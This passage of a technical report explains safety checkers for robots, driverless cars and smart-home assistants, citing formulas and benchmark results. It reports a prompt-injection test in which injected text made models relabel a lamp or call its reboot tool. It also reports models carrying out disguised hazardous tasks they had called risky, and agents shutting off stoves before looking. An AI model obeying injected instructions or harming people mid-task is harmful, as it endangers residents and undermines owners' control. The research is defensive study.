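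Each plan must end in a state that is safe indefinitely. For a car, a standstill usually qualifies, and a later section on fallbacks covers the exceptions. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues required simulated F-16s to end up flying almost level and moving steadily apart. Their backup planner was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the checker was set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle, the checker rejected 10 proposals, and all 12 robots still reached their targets without colliding.

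With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot more than the minimum allowed. A margin this small is safe only if the checker's model of the aircraft is accurate, and in this experiment the model and the simulated aircraft used the same equations. A checker can allow for error by calculating every position that a machine might reach, not just the most likely one. This calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop for seven robots.

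In these simulations, one plan covered every aircraft or robot, but a taxi doesn't control the cyclist or the car in front. Someone has to decide how badly other road users might behave before the taxi's checker can classify any plan as safe.

### How far to stay behind another car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such assumptions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't protect itself against every possible move by the cars around it. They therefore aim for an automated car that never causes a collision and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

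Their simplest rule covers following another car. It assumes that the leading car suddenly brakes as hard as *B*. The following car takes a response time *ρ* to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder until it stops. If the follower's speed is *v* and the leader's is *u*, the minimum safe gap is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

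If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the leading car.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Travel at the current speed before reacting | 10.00 m |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra travel from accelerating in that time | 0.25 m |
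| (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* | Braking distance from the new speed of 21 m/s | 55.13 m |
| −*u*²/2*B* | Distance the leader covers while stopping | −25.00 m |
| *d* | Minimum safe gap | about 40.4 m |

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough, because the gap between them is smallest either at the start or at the end. The follower brakes less hard than the leader, so after their speeds match, the leader is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

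The answer depends heavily on the braking assumptions. The next table keeps the other values the same.

| Follower's braking | Leader brakes at 8 m/s² | Leader brakes at 10 m/s² | Leader stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 45.4 m | 65.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 27.0 m | 47.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 17.8 m | 37.8 m |

A developer can almost halve the gap by assuming that the taxi will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, but this is safe only if the tyres and the road allow it. Underestimating how hard the leader can brake is also dangerous. If the taxi keeps the 40.4-metre gap but the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, in the worst case the taxi needs 5 metres more than it has and hits the stationary car at about 6 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their proof fails in this situation. They want regulators to set these values, because a developer that assumes the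 worst about every other driver will produce a car that obstructs traffic.

When the gap becomes too small, the car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped while the gap is unsafe. The gap rule works like a Simplex switching rule, with braking as the trusted controller. The checker can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and apply the strictest one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the gap rule, along with its counterpart for cars heading towards each other, in which both must brake.

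The formula also applies to the taxi's plan to pull out around the van, because the cyclist 8 metres behind would then be the follower. Suppose, for illustration, that the cyclist rides at 6 m/s, takes a second to react, might accelerate at 1 m/s² and can brake at 3 m/s², while the taxi travels at 10 m/s and could brake at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 8.4 metres, so the checker should reject the manoeuvre. It can do so only if the sensors have detected the cyclist.

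### Correcting an action instead of rejecting it

Handing control to a trusted controller interrupts the machine's task. A safety filter is a less disruptive checker that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one it classifies as safe. Many filters use a barrier function, written *h*, to measure the remaining safety margin. Its value is positive inside the safety limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.

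Suppose the household robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. If *d* is the distance between them, the barrier function is *h* = *d* − 0.5. The filter lets the margin shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

Here *γ* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If the margin shrinks as fast as this condition allows, it follows the curve *h*(0)e^(−*γt*), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If the margin shrinks more slowly, it stays above that curve. A robot that starts outside the 0.5-metre limit will therefore stay outside it.

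If the person is standing still and the robot approaches at speed *s*, the margin shrinks at the rate *s*. With *γ* equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes:

*s* ≤ *d* − 0.5

When the robot is 1.1 metres from the person, it may approach at up to 0.6 m/s. If the recommender proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter lowers it to 0.6 m/s, the closest permitted speed. It leaves a proposal of 0.4 m/s unchanged. If the recommender proposes 1.0 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces only the speed towards the person, so the robot can still steer around them.

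The same method works for more complicated machines. If the machine's state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* when it carries out action *u*, the filter solves this problem in each cycle, where *u*₀ is the proposed action:

minimise ½‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*)·[*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + *γh*(*x*) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇*h* describes how the margin changes with each part of the state. The condition is linear in *u*, so standard software can find the answer within milliseconds.

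The guarantee depends on the machine being able to carry out the corrected action. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the gap between them must shrink at no more than 0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.4 m/s. If a wall blocks it, no permitted action exists and the robot needs a fallback. The choice of *γ* also affects how hard the robot must brake. With *γ* equal to 2, the robot could keep approaching at 1.0 m/s until it was 1 metre away, but would then have to slow down at up to 2 m/s², compared with at most 0.6 m/s² in the original example.

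The guarantee also depends on accurate distance measurements. If the robot's sensor overestimates every distance by 0.3 metres, it reads 1.4 metres at a true distance of 1.1, so the filter permits 0.9 m/s instead of 0.6. The robot can keep approaching until the sensor reads 0.5 metres, when the true distance is 0.2. A log of the filter's calculations would show no violation, because the filter met its condition in every cycle. Engineers who know that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres can subtract that amount from each reading, but the robot will then stay 0.8 metres away whenever the sensor is accurate, which may be too far to hand someone a glass.

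### Filters on vision-language-action models

A filter is attractive for a household robot because it works without retraining the vision-language-action model. However, it must distinguish obstacles from the objects the robot has to touch. If the instruction is to pick up a cup, the filter must let the robot touch the cup but prevent it from hitting the vase nearby. Earlier filters used a separate vision-language model to identify the obstacles. Because such models are slow, the filters ran them only once, at the start of a task, and the information became outdated if anything moved.

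Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found a faster way to identify the target object, using the robot's own model. Models of this type contain many attention heads, which give more weight to some parts of an image than to others. In π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, one head reliably gave the most weight to the object that the arm was about to approach. At each step, the filter scores each object by adding up its weight over recent images and dividing by its visible area, so that large objects don't score higher merely because of their size. If one object has a clearly higher score than the rest, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. It then makes the smallest correction to the robot's action that satisfies a barrier condition.

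The team tested the filter in simulation on four groups of tasks. They compared it with the unfiltered model and with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The table shows averages over the four groups. A safe completion means the robot finished the task without a collision.

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle near target | Collisions, still obstacle in path | Collisions, moving obstacle | Safe completions, moving obstacle |
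|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 77% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle position fixed at start | 18% | 24% | 71% | 26% |
| Attention-guided | 24% | 31% | 27% | 56% |

With stationary obstacles, the attention-guided filter did slightly worse than the filter given exact positions, as expected. With moving obstacles, it did far better, because the other filter was still avoiding places the obstacles had left.

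Even so, the robot collided in about a quarter of the attempts. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit things, and its estimates of where objects are can be wrong. Park and colleagues also relaxed the mathematical condition for keeping two shapes apart, and they call the result a practical margin, not a formal guarantee. The filter also now takes its information from the model that recommends the actions. If the model mistakes the vase for the cup, the head will probably point to the vase, and the filter will stop protecting it. Speed is also a constraint, since the filter used 49 of the 50 milliseconds available in each cycle on a powerful workstation.

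A filter can also prevent every collision and still leave the robot rarely able to finish its task. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm on putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. They trained two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on demonstrations in which a person guided the arm along a clear, direct path, then tested them with an obstacle blocking that path. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every trial, though π0.5 still completed 30 percent of the sponge trials and 45 percent of the drawer trials. With a filter, the arm hit nothing, but π0.5 completed each task in only 1 of 20 trials (5 percent).

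The cause is the distribution shift described in the first section, here produced by the filter's corrections. A correction pushes the arm off the direct path into positions the demonstrations never covered, so the model's next proposal is unreliable, even though the filter prevents a collision.

To address this, Huang and colleagues changed the demonstrations. They kept the total at 200 per task but replaced 150 of the direct ones. In one version, people completed the task along curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way. In the other, they guided the arm over or around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 trials that were completed safely.

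| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The variety of the demonstrations seems to matter more than their number. With only 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the two new methods reached 60 and 50 percent on the sponge task with π0.5, compared with 5 percent for direct paths. Training on one task also helped with the other. π0.5 safely closed the drawer in 65 percent of trials when half of its training data showed the sponge task with obstacles and the other half showed the drawer task without them.

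The paper also contains a proof that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations that the filter creates. The proof assumes that the new demonstrations resemble those situations more than the old ones do, which a developer can't confirm before deployment. It also treats the situations as fixed, although a retrained model will propose different actions and so encounter different situations. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof that adding demonstrations helps.

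The filter was still needed after training on better demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80 percent of trials after training on varied paths and in 65 percent after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 percent. With the filter, the arm had no collisions in the 240 trials summarized in the table. This is still compatible with a true rate of about one collision in 80 trials, and each trial had a single stationary obstacle on a tabletop.

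### Does a checker cost too much or just move the problem?

A common objection is that a checker cautious enough to be safe will ruin the machine's performance. A checker could easily keep a parked taxi safe by rejecting every action, but the taxi could not carry passengers. Unnecessary interventions, such as needless hard braking, can also be dangerous.

Better switching rules can remove much of the excess caution. In Mehmood and colleagues' simulation with four aircraft, the original collision-avoidance networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The black-box design let them come within 1,600 feet, just outside the 1,500-foot limit, and they flew much straighter routes. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* describes how to derive the switching rule automatically from a barrier function. In simulations of small electricity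 networks, the rule took control from an unsafe recommender, on average, only a few control periods before the recommender would have broken a limit. Both results come from simulations with good models of the machine. Where the model is poor, the checker needs wider margins, and some of the performance loss returns.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that counting a filter's interventions is the wrong way to measure how much it harms task performance. A filter can make the smallest possible correction at every step and still cause the task to fail, because the recommender can't continue from the resulting state. Developers therefore need to train and test the recommender with the filter attached.

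The other half of the objection, that a checker only moves the problem into perception, is partly true, as the robot that came within 0.2 metres of a person shows. The usual reply is that the checker needs less information than the recommender. To stop in time, the rover needs only the distance to the nearest object. It doesn't have to identify the object or find a way around it. A laser scanner measures this distance directly, so Nesti and colleagues kept camera images out of the monitor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that developers can test perception on recorded data, because a car's decisions have little effect on whether its sensors recognise what is in front of them. They also recommend using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object.

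This reply works well when a measurement has a known error, because engineers can cover it with a margin. It is weaker when the sensors miss an object completely. No margin would protect the cyclist who disappeared in low sun, because the checker has no distance to apply it to. Extra sensors of a different type help, as does detecting unreliable readings, which a later section covers. Even perfect distance measurements would not show that the cup the household robot is about to carry over a child's head is full of boiling water.

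## Judging hazards that depend on meaning, in homes and with language-driven robots

Limits on speed, force and distance, including those set by barrier functions, do not depend on what an object is or what it contains. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts a metal object in a microwave, with much the same movement it would use for a bowl of soup. A temperature limit would similarly miss the cloth left in the oven, because the temperature is normal. To stop these actions, a checker has to identify the objects and use some knowledge of how they interact.

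Such hazards arise in three ways. A request can be harmful in itself, such as an instruction to put a knife on a baby, and a checker could catch it from the words alone. An innocent request can be dangerous because of the scene, such as a request to close the microwave while a cat is in the path of the door, so the checker also needs the camera image. The machine can also create a hazard while carrying out the task, for example by cooking a meal as asked and leaving the burner on. Neither the request nor the starting scene reveals this hazard, so the checker has to follow the whole task. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of this problem, IS-Bench, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 81.3 percent of household tasks but only 33.8 percent safely.

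### Harmless instructions in dangerous scenes

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built LBJ-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a robot's model refuses a task that can only end in harm. They took hazards from British housing guidance, an international guide to child safety and surveys of home-insurance claims and accidents, and kept those that a robot arm could cause on a simulated table. The resulting 91 scenes cover fire, hot objects, collisions and falls, electricity, poisoning and property damage. Another 12 scenes involve similar tasks with nothing at risk, such as closing a microwave when its door is clear.

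Each hazardous scene has a plain instruction and three disguised versions. One version replaces the names of dangerous objects with their colour or position, a second adds a role and an everyday reason, and the third does both. The team defined a harmful state for each scene, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner. Software checks the simulator after every step and records harm if that state occurs, even if the model refuses afterwards. Three people reviewed every hazardous instruction with its scene, and all three judged that carrying it out would endanger a person, an animal or property.

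The team tested twelve vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Each model controlled the arm by choosing from simple actions such as "pick", "place" and "refuse". In a separate test, the team showed each model the same images and instructions without giving it control, and asked whether following the instructions would be a safety risk. The table gives results for the disguised instructions. In the remaining episodes, the robot failed for another reason, such as a missed grasp.

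| Model | Called the task risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm | Completed the safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
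| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 33.3% |

The last three models caused little harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. Most of the others called a task risky when asked, then often carried it out when they controlled the arm. The disguises made little difference. Harm occurred in 37.5 percent of episodes with the plain instructions and in 34.9 to 40.5 percent with the disguised ones. The rate depended more on how much of the danger the original instruction revealed. It was 25.2 percent when the words alone showed the danger and 49.7 percent when only the image did.

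The overall harm rate mixes hazards of very different severity. Claude Fable 5.2 caused no harm in the scenes with hot objects, collisions or electricity. Poisoning scenes made up 56 of its 71 harmful episodes. In these, the robot puts a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner beside food or within reach of a baby or kitten. Chang and colleagues count such a placement the same as shutting a door on a kitten, but a hazard analysis would rate the two separately.

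To find out why the agents caused harm, the team examined the short notes each model wrote after choosing its actions. In 48.7 percent of harmful episodes, the notes never mentioned the victim or the danger. Claude Fable 5.2's notes usually mentioned a danger, but often the wrong one. For example, it put medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the baby. A note can leave out something that influenced the choice, so changes to the prompt provide better evidence. When the team reminded the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings, the rate of harm fell from 37.4 to 30.4 percent. Asking for reasoning before each action barely changed the rate.

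The team also tested eight vision-language-action models. These output only movements, so the closest they can come to refusing is to stay still. Only OpenVLA did this, in 4.4 percent of hazardous episodes. The team then trained three of the models further on demonstrations that contained no hazards.

| Model | Harm before | Harm after | Safe tasks before | Safe tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
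| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 38.9% |

As the models became more capable, they did more damage, so a manufacturer can't assume that a clumsy robot's low accident rate will last once the robot improves. A version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained for safety caused harm in 20.9 percent of episodes, slightly more than the ordinary version.

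### Working out what an alarm means

In LBJ-Bench's hazardous scenes, the right response is always to refuse. A robot that looks after a home also has to decide when to intervene. ElMallah and colleagues' benchmark puts a simulated robot in a house with cameras, sensors and connected appliances, and gives it 20 tasks. Four of them begin with the same smoke alarm, but each has a different cause: an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. The robot should turn off the stove and call the emergency services if the pan is on fire, but leave the stove on if the resident is cooking. A fixed rule can't distinguish these cases. IoTGuard, an older system, can for example enforce a rule that the water valve closes whenever a leak sensor is wet, which would cut off the water after a harmless spill.

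The team ran six models twice on every task. The best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 12 of the 20 tasks in each run. Across all models, 122 of 240 episodes failed. The robot took a forbidden action in 42 of these and missed a required intervention in 16. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini Robotics-ER 2 issued 40 commands to shut off the stove or water after alarms, 39 of them before taking any picture. GPT-6 Astra turned off the stove within 0.6 seconds both when there was a fire and when the resident was cooking. In the cooking case, it identified the cook about 15 seconds later.

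An interrupted meal does far less harm than a house fire, and ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring treats an unnecessary intervention and a missed emergency as equal failures. But the robot usually had time to look before acting. The overheating pan took 170 seconds to ignite after the alarm, and the models that looked first typically acted within 17 to 25 seconds of simulated time. The simulation paused while a model computed its answer, but when the team replayed the episodes with those delays added, only one result changed.

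A more restrained model isn't necessarily safer. Gemma 4 31B took no forbidden actions in the main runs in the main house, but it made only 1 of 20 required emergency calls across all its tests there. Its restraint also depended on the house. Eight of ten other homes included a test with a resident cooking, and in seven of them the model turned off the stove. Across all ten, it completed 42.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 60.3 percent for the same mix of tasks in the main house.

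### Spotting an unsafe action in time

A separate model could watch the robot and stop it when an action becomes dangerous. Pu and colleagues tested models for this task on 438 videos of robots about to cause harm, made with a physics simulator and a video generator. People marked when the dangerous movement first became visible and when it became too late to prevent the harm. The best time to warn was after the first point and at least 200 milliseconds before the second.

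GPT-5.1 warned at the best time in 13.9 percent of videos, warned before any danger was visible in 37.9 percent, and missed the danger in 29.2 percent. The highest-scoring model, InternVL3.5-8B, warned at the best time in 22.2 percent but too early in 53.9 percent. Every video contains a hazard, so these results don't measure how often a model would interrupt ordinary chores, though the early warnings suggest it would do so often.

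Large models reason better about unusual hazards than small ones but take longer to answer. Pu and colleagues therefore combined the two. The small model labels each video frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once, and a yellow label sends recent frames to the larger model. The small model keeps labelling frames while the larger one runs, and can still stop the robot. The combination scored 24.9 out of 100 for timely warnings, compared with 18.0 for the small model alone. Its average delay was 3.10 seconds. In that time, for example, an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second would travel about 1.5 metres. A check this slow suits hazards that develop gradually, or decisions made before the arm starts to move.

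### From a spoken request to a device command

A language model can cause physical effects in a connected home even without a robot. Suppose someone asks an assistant to warm up the kitchen. The assistant's software gives the language model the request and a list of tools, which are functions the model may call. The model calls one tool to list the kitchen's devices and another to read the temperature. It then outputs a structured command that names a device, an operation and a value. Ordinary software checks the command and sends it to the device, which returns a confirmation or an error. The model uses this reply to choose its next step.

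*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this process with 18 models and 600 requests. Its simulated devices follow Matter, an industry standard for connected home products. GPT-5.1 completed 86 percent of explicit commands, but only 60 percent of those set for a later time and 56 percent of those that coordinated several devices. A model can also issue a valid command that doesn't do what the user asked. When asked to warm a kitchen that had no heat pump, GPT-4.1 turned on the one in the living room.

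Error messages explain much of the gap between immediate and scheduled commands. In more than 40 percent of successful explicit commands, the model had first made an invalid call and then corrected it. With a scheduled command, the software confirms only that it has stored the command, so the model receives no error if the command later fails. An oven could then stay on past its scheduled shut-off, so it should have its own timer. Asking GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules fixed at most 18.5 percent of failures on one type of task and none on another. When told that a command had failed, it recovered in 55 to 67 percent of cases. *SMH-Bench* (2026) shows a similar weakness in a different simulator, where the best of 13 models completed 85.2 percent of all tasks but only 64.0 percent of those that set up an automation.

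The assistant also has to tell whether anyone was speaking to it. *PromptShield Home* (2026) contains 19 recorded household scenarios, seven of which include speech that wasn't meant for the assistant and that it should not act on.

Restricted permissions limit the damage from all these errors. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected language models to Home Assistant, an open-source home automation system. They gave the agent a fixed set of tools and a temporary access token that the owner could revoke. The agent had no access to the operating system or network settings, and the home contained no critical devices. When the researchers asked for restricted information, the agent tried to get it with its tools but failed.

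The models' uneven performance is a good reason for such restrictions. On a score that penalises both missing and unnecessary commands, the best result was 89.9 percent for requests involving several devices, but only 48.6 percent for responses to problems such as power cuts and failed automations. The second figure has a margin of 10 points either way because there were only 25 test cases.

Permissions also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) describes a test in which five models controlled a lamp, using tools to set its brightness, change its label or reboot it. In 153 of 160 calls made after an injection, the model copied the hidden text into the label. In the other seven, it followed the instruction and called the reboot tool. A token that doesn't permit rebooting would stop those seven calls.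 The copying is harder to stop because the text is a valid label, and another model might read it later.

A permission can restrict which devices an assistant controls, which operations it performs, what values it sets and when. For example, it can prevent the assistant from unlocking the front door or setting the oven above 250°C. But a permission that lets the assistant set the oven to 220°C for bread also lets it do so when there is a cloth inside.

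### Safety rules in ordinary language

One way to deal with objects like the cloth is to let people write rules about them. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) built a safety filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box". People can change the rule by editing the instruction, without retraining the filter.

Like a barrier function, the method starts with a safety margin *h*(*s*) for each state *s*, here the distance between the robot and the named object minus the minimum allowed. Because the arm can't always stop in time, the filter needs the worst margin the robot will experience if it acts as safely as possible from now on. This value, *V*, satisfies:

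*V*(*s*) = min{*h*(*s*), max *V*(*s*′)}

Here *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. If *V* is negative, the robot can no longer avoid breaking the rule. A neural network learns to estimate this value for each proposed action, using the camera images, the robot's position and the written rule. If the estimate for a proposed action is too low, the filter samples alternatives and, among those that pass, picks the one closest to the proposal.

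In simulation, the filter reduced collisions on a block-placing task from 76 to 46 percent, but successful placements fell from 100 to 40 percent. On a wiping task, collisions fell from 84 to 72 percent, while the share of dirt wiped fell from 62 to 6 percent. A version given exact object positions also had a 46 percent collision rate on the placing task, so poor vision doesn't fully explain these results.

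The filter did respond to the words. In a separate placing test, the researchers steered the robot towards either the named obstacle or an object that the rule didn't mention. It touched the named obstacle in 26 percent of trials and the unmentioned object in 74 percent. With objects new to the filter, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so naming an object gave it little extra protection. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee the robot will obey a rule.

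Another approach is to translate each rule into formal logic. ElMallah and colleagues describe RoboGuard, in which a language model uses a map of labelled objects to turn safety rules into precise statements about what must always or never happen. Software then checks the robot's plan against these statements. When attackers tried to trick the robot, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. The logical check is exact, but if the map labels a bottle of bleach as juice, the software will check the plan against the wrong rule.

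Training a filter like Tabbara and colleagues' also requires many examples labelled as safe or unsafe. Software can calculate distances, but no simple formula determines whether a robot has spilled a drink or left a stack unstable. The researchers therefore tested whether eleven vision-language models could supply the labels. Each model received a rule to avoid certain objects and 500 simulated scenes, half of which showed a violation, such as an object the robot had knocked over.

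| Model | Violations identified | Safe scenes identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100.0% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100.0% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0.0% | 100.0% |
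| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, missed 109 of the 250 violations. Two models called every scene safe and scored 50 percent overall. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most violations, but as a checker it would have stopped the robot in almost two thirds of the safe scenes. The test was hard partly because each model saw only one moment, which may not show that an object has moved. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon.

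### Using one model to check another

LBJ-Bench provides the best argument for checking tasks with a second model, or even a second call to the same one. When asked separately about each task, GPT-6 Astra classified 89.0 percent of the hazardous ones as risky. If the robot's software had run this check beforehand and refused every task classified as risky, at most 11.0 percent of the hazardous tasks could have ended in harm, compared with the 39.2 percent that did. Asking about danger separately can therefore bring out knowledge that the model doesn't use while controlling the arm.

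However, Chang and colleagues asked this question only about hazardous tasks. A model that called everything risky would have scored 100 percent, so the result doesn't show how many safe tasks such a check would block. ElMallah and colleagues cite two reasons for concern. In SafeAgentBench, a filter that stopped unsafe steps also blocked many safe tasks. In SmartBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 78 percent of normal household device logs as anomalous.

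Developers need to measure both kinds of error and choose a balance between them. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compares models, image histories and inputs, and concludes that the best set-up depends on the safety aim. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may be too high, which makes it a poor basis for this choice.

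A checker with high average accuracy can still make the same mistakes as the recommender, as when an oven's recommender and checker both misjudge an unfamiliar dish. Developers should test a checker on actions that the recommender proposes. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a checker trained to judge robot actions by first generating images of their likely outcome, which takes about 29 milliseconds. Its accuracy, with safe and unsafe actions weighted equally, was 95.7 percent on benchmark questions but 85.3 percent on the robot's own proposals. Even with perfect outcome images from a simulator, accuracy on those proposals rose only to 89.9 percent, so better predictions alone wouldn't fully close the gap.

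Using models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

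Those tests didn't involve physical danger, but the LBJ-Bench results follow a similar pattern. Nine models from six developers caused harm in at least 60 percent of the poisoning episodes, and the other three could rarely do any task. Asking about the risk separately would have helped to some extent. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 71 of its 75 poisoning episodes, but it called all but 30 tasks risky across all the categories, so it must have called at least 45 of the 75 poisoning tasks risky.

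A robot could also stop whenever any one of several models flags a task as unsafe, instead of following the majority. This would catch more hazards but also cause more false alarms. For illustration, if five models each wrongly blocked 5 percent of safe tasks, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 23 percent of safe tasks.

A sensor of a different type can detect some hazards that both the first model and a second model would miss. A smoke sensor in the oven can't identify a cloth, but it can respond when the cloth starts to smoulder, even if both models classified the camera image as an empty oven.

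## Recognising when the AI's recommendation cannot be relied on

In a silent failure, a machine acts with high confidence on false information about its surroundings and gives no warning. The taxi that stopped detecting a cyclist in low sun was an example.

### From a stale map to a collision course

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes how an out-of-date map could cause such a failure in a warehouse. A robot receives an instruction to drive to a pallet. Its map shows a clear aisle, but somebody has since left an obstacle there. The recommender proposes a shortcut down the aisle at 1.2 m/s. A filter for harmful instructions passes the instruction because driving to a pallet is harmless. The low-level controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid, which puts the robot on a collision course with the obstacle.

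In Or's example, the robot takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps 0.2 metres in reserve, so it needs this much space:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

If the robot's sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the checker should refuse the command. Slowing to 1.0 m/s would be enough, because the robot would then need only 0.76 metres. The checker could do this calculation correctly and still approve the shortcut if it took the distance from the old map, so it also has to test whether the map is recent enough to use.

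A silent failure occurred in October 2023, when a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, she fell out of the laser scanner's view, and the software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. The car stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her. An engineering report quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian …* found that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera. The Autopian adds that the car finally stopped because her body caused a wheel-speed fault, not because the software had detected a person.

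Road closures can also contradict what a taxi's software assumes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. Closed freeway lanes led to a further recall in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Possible causes of such errors include an old map and a failure to recognise a sign or a row of cones.

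### What a monitor can measure

The recommender's confidence is easy to obtain but is weak evidence of safety. The recommender calculates it from the same inputs as the action, so an incorrect map can lead to a wrong recommendation with high confidence. Monitors therefore look for other signs that a recommendation is unreliable.

| Signal | What the monitor compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
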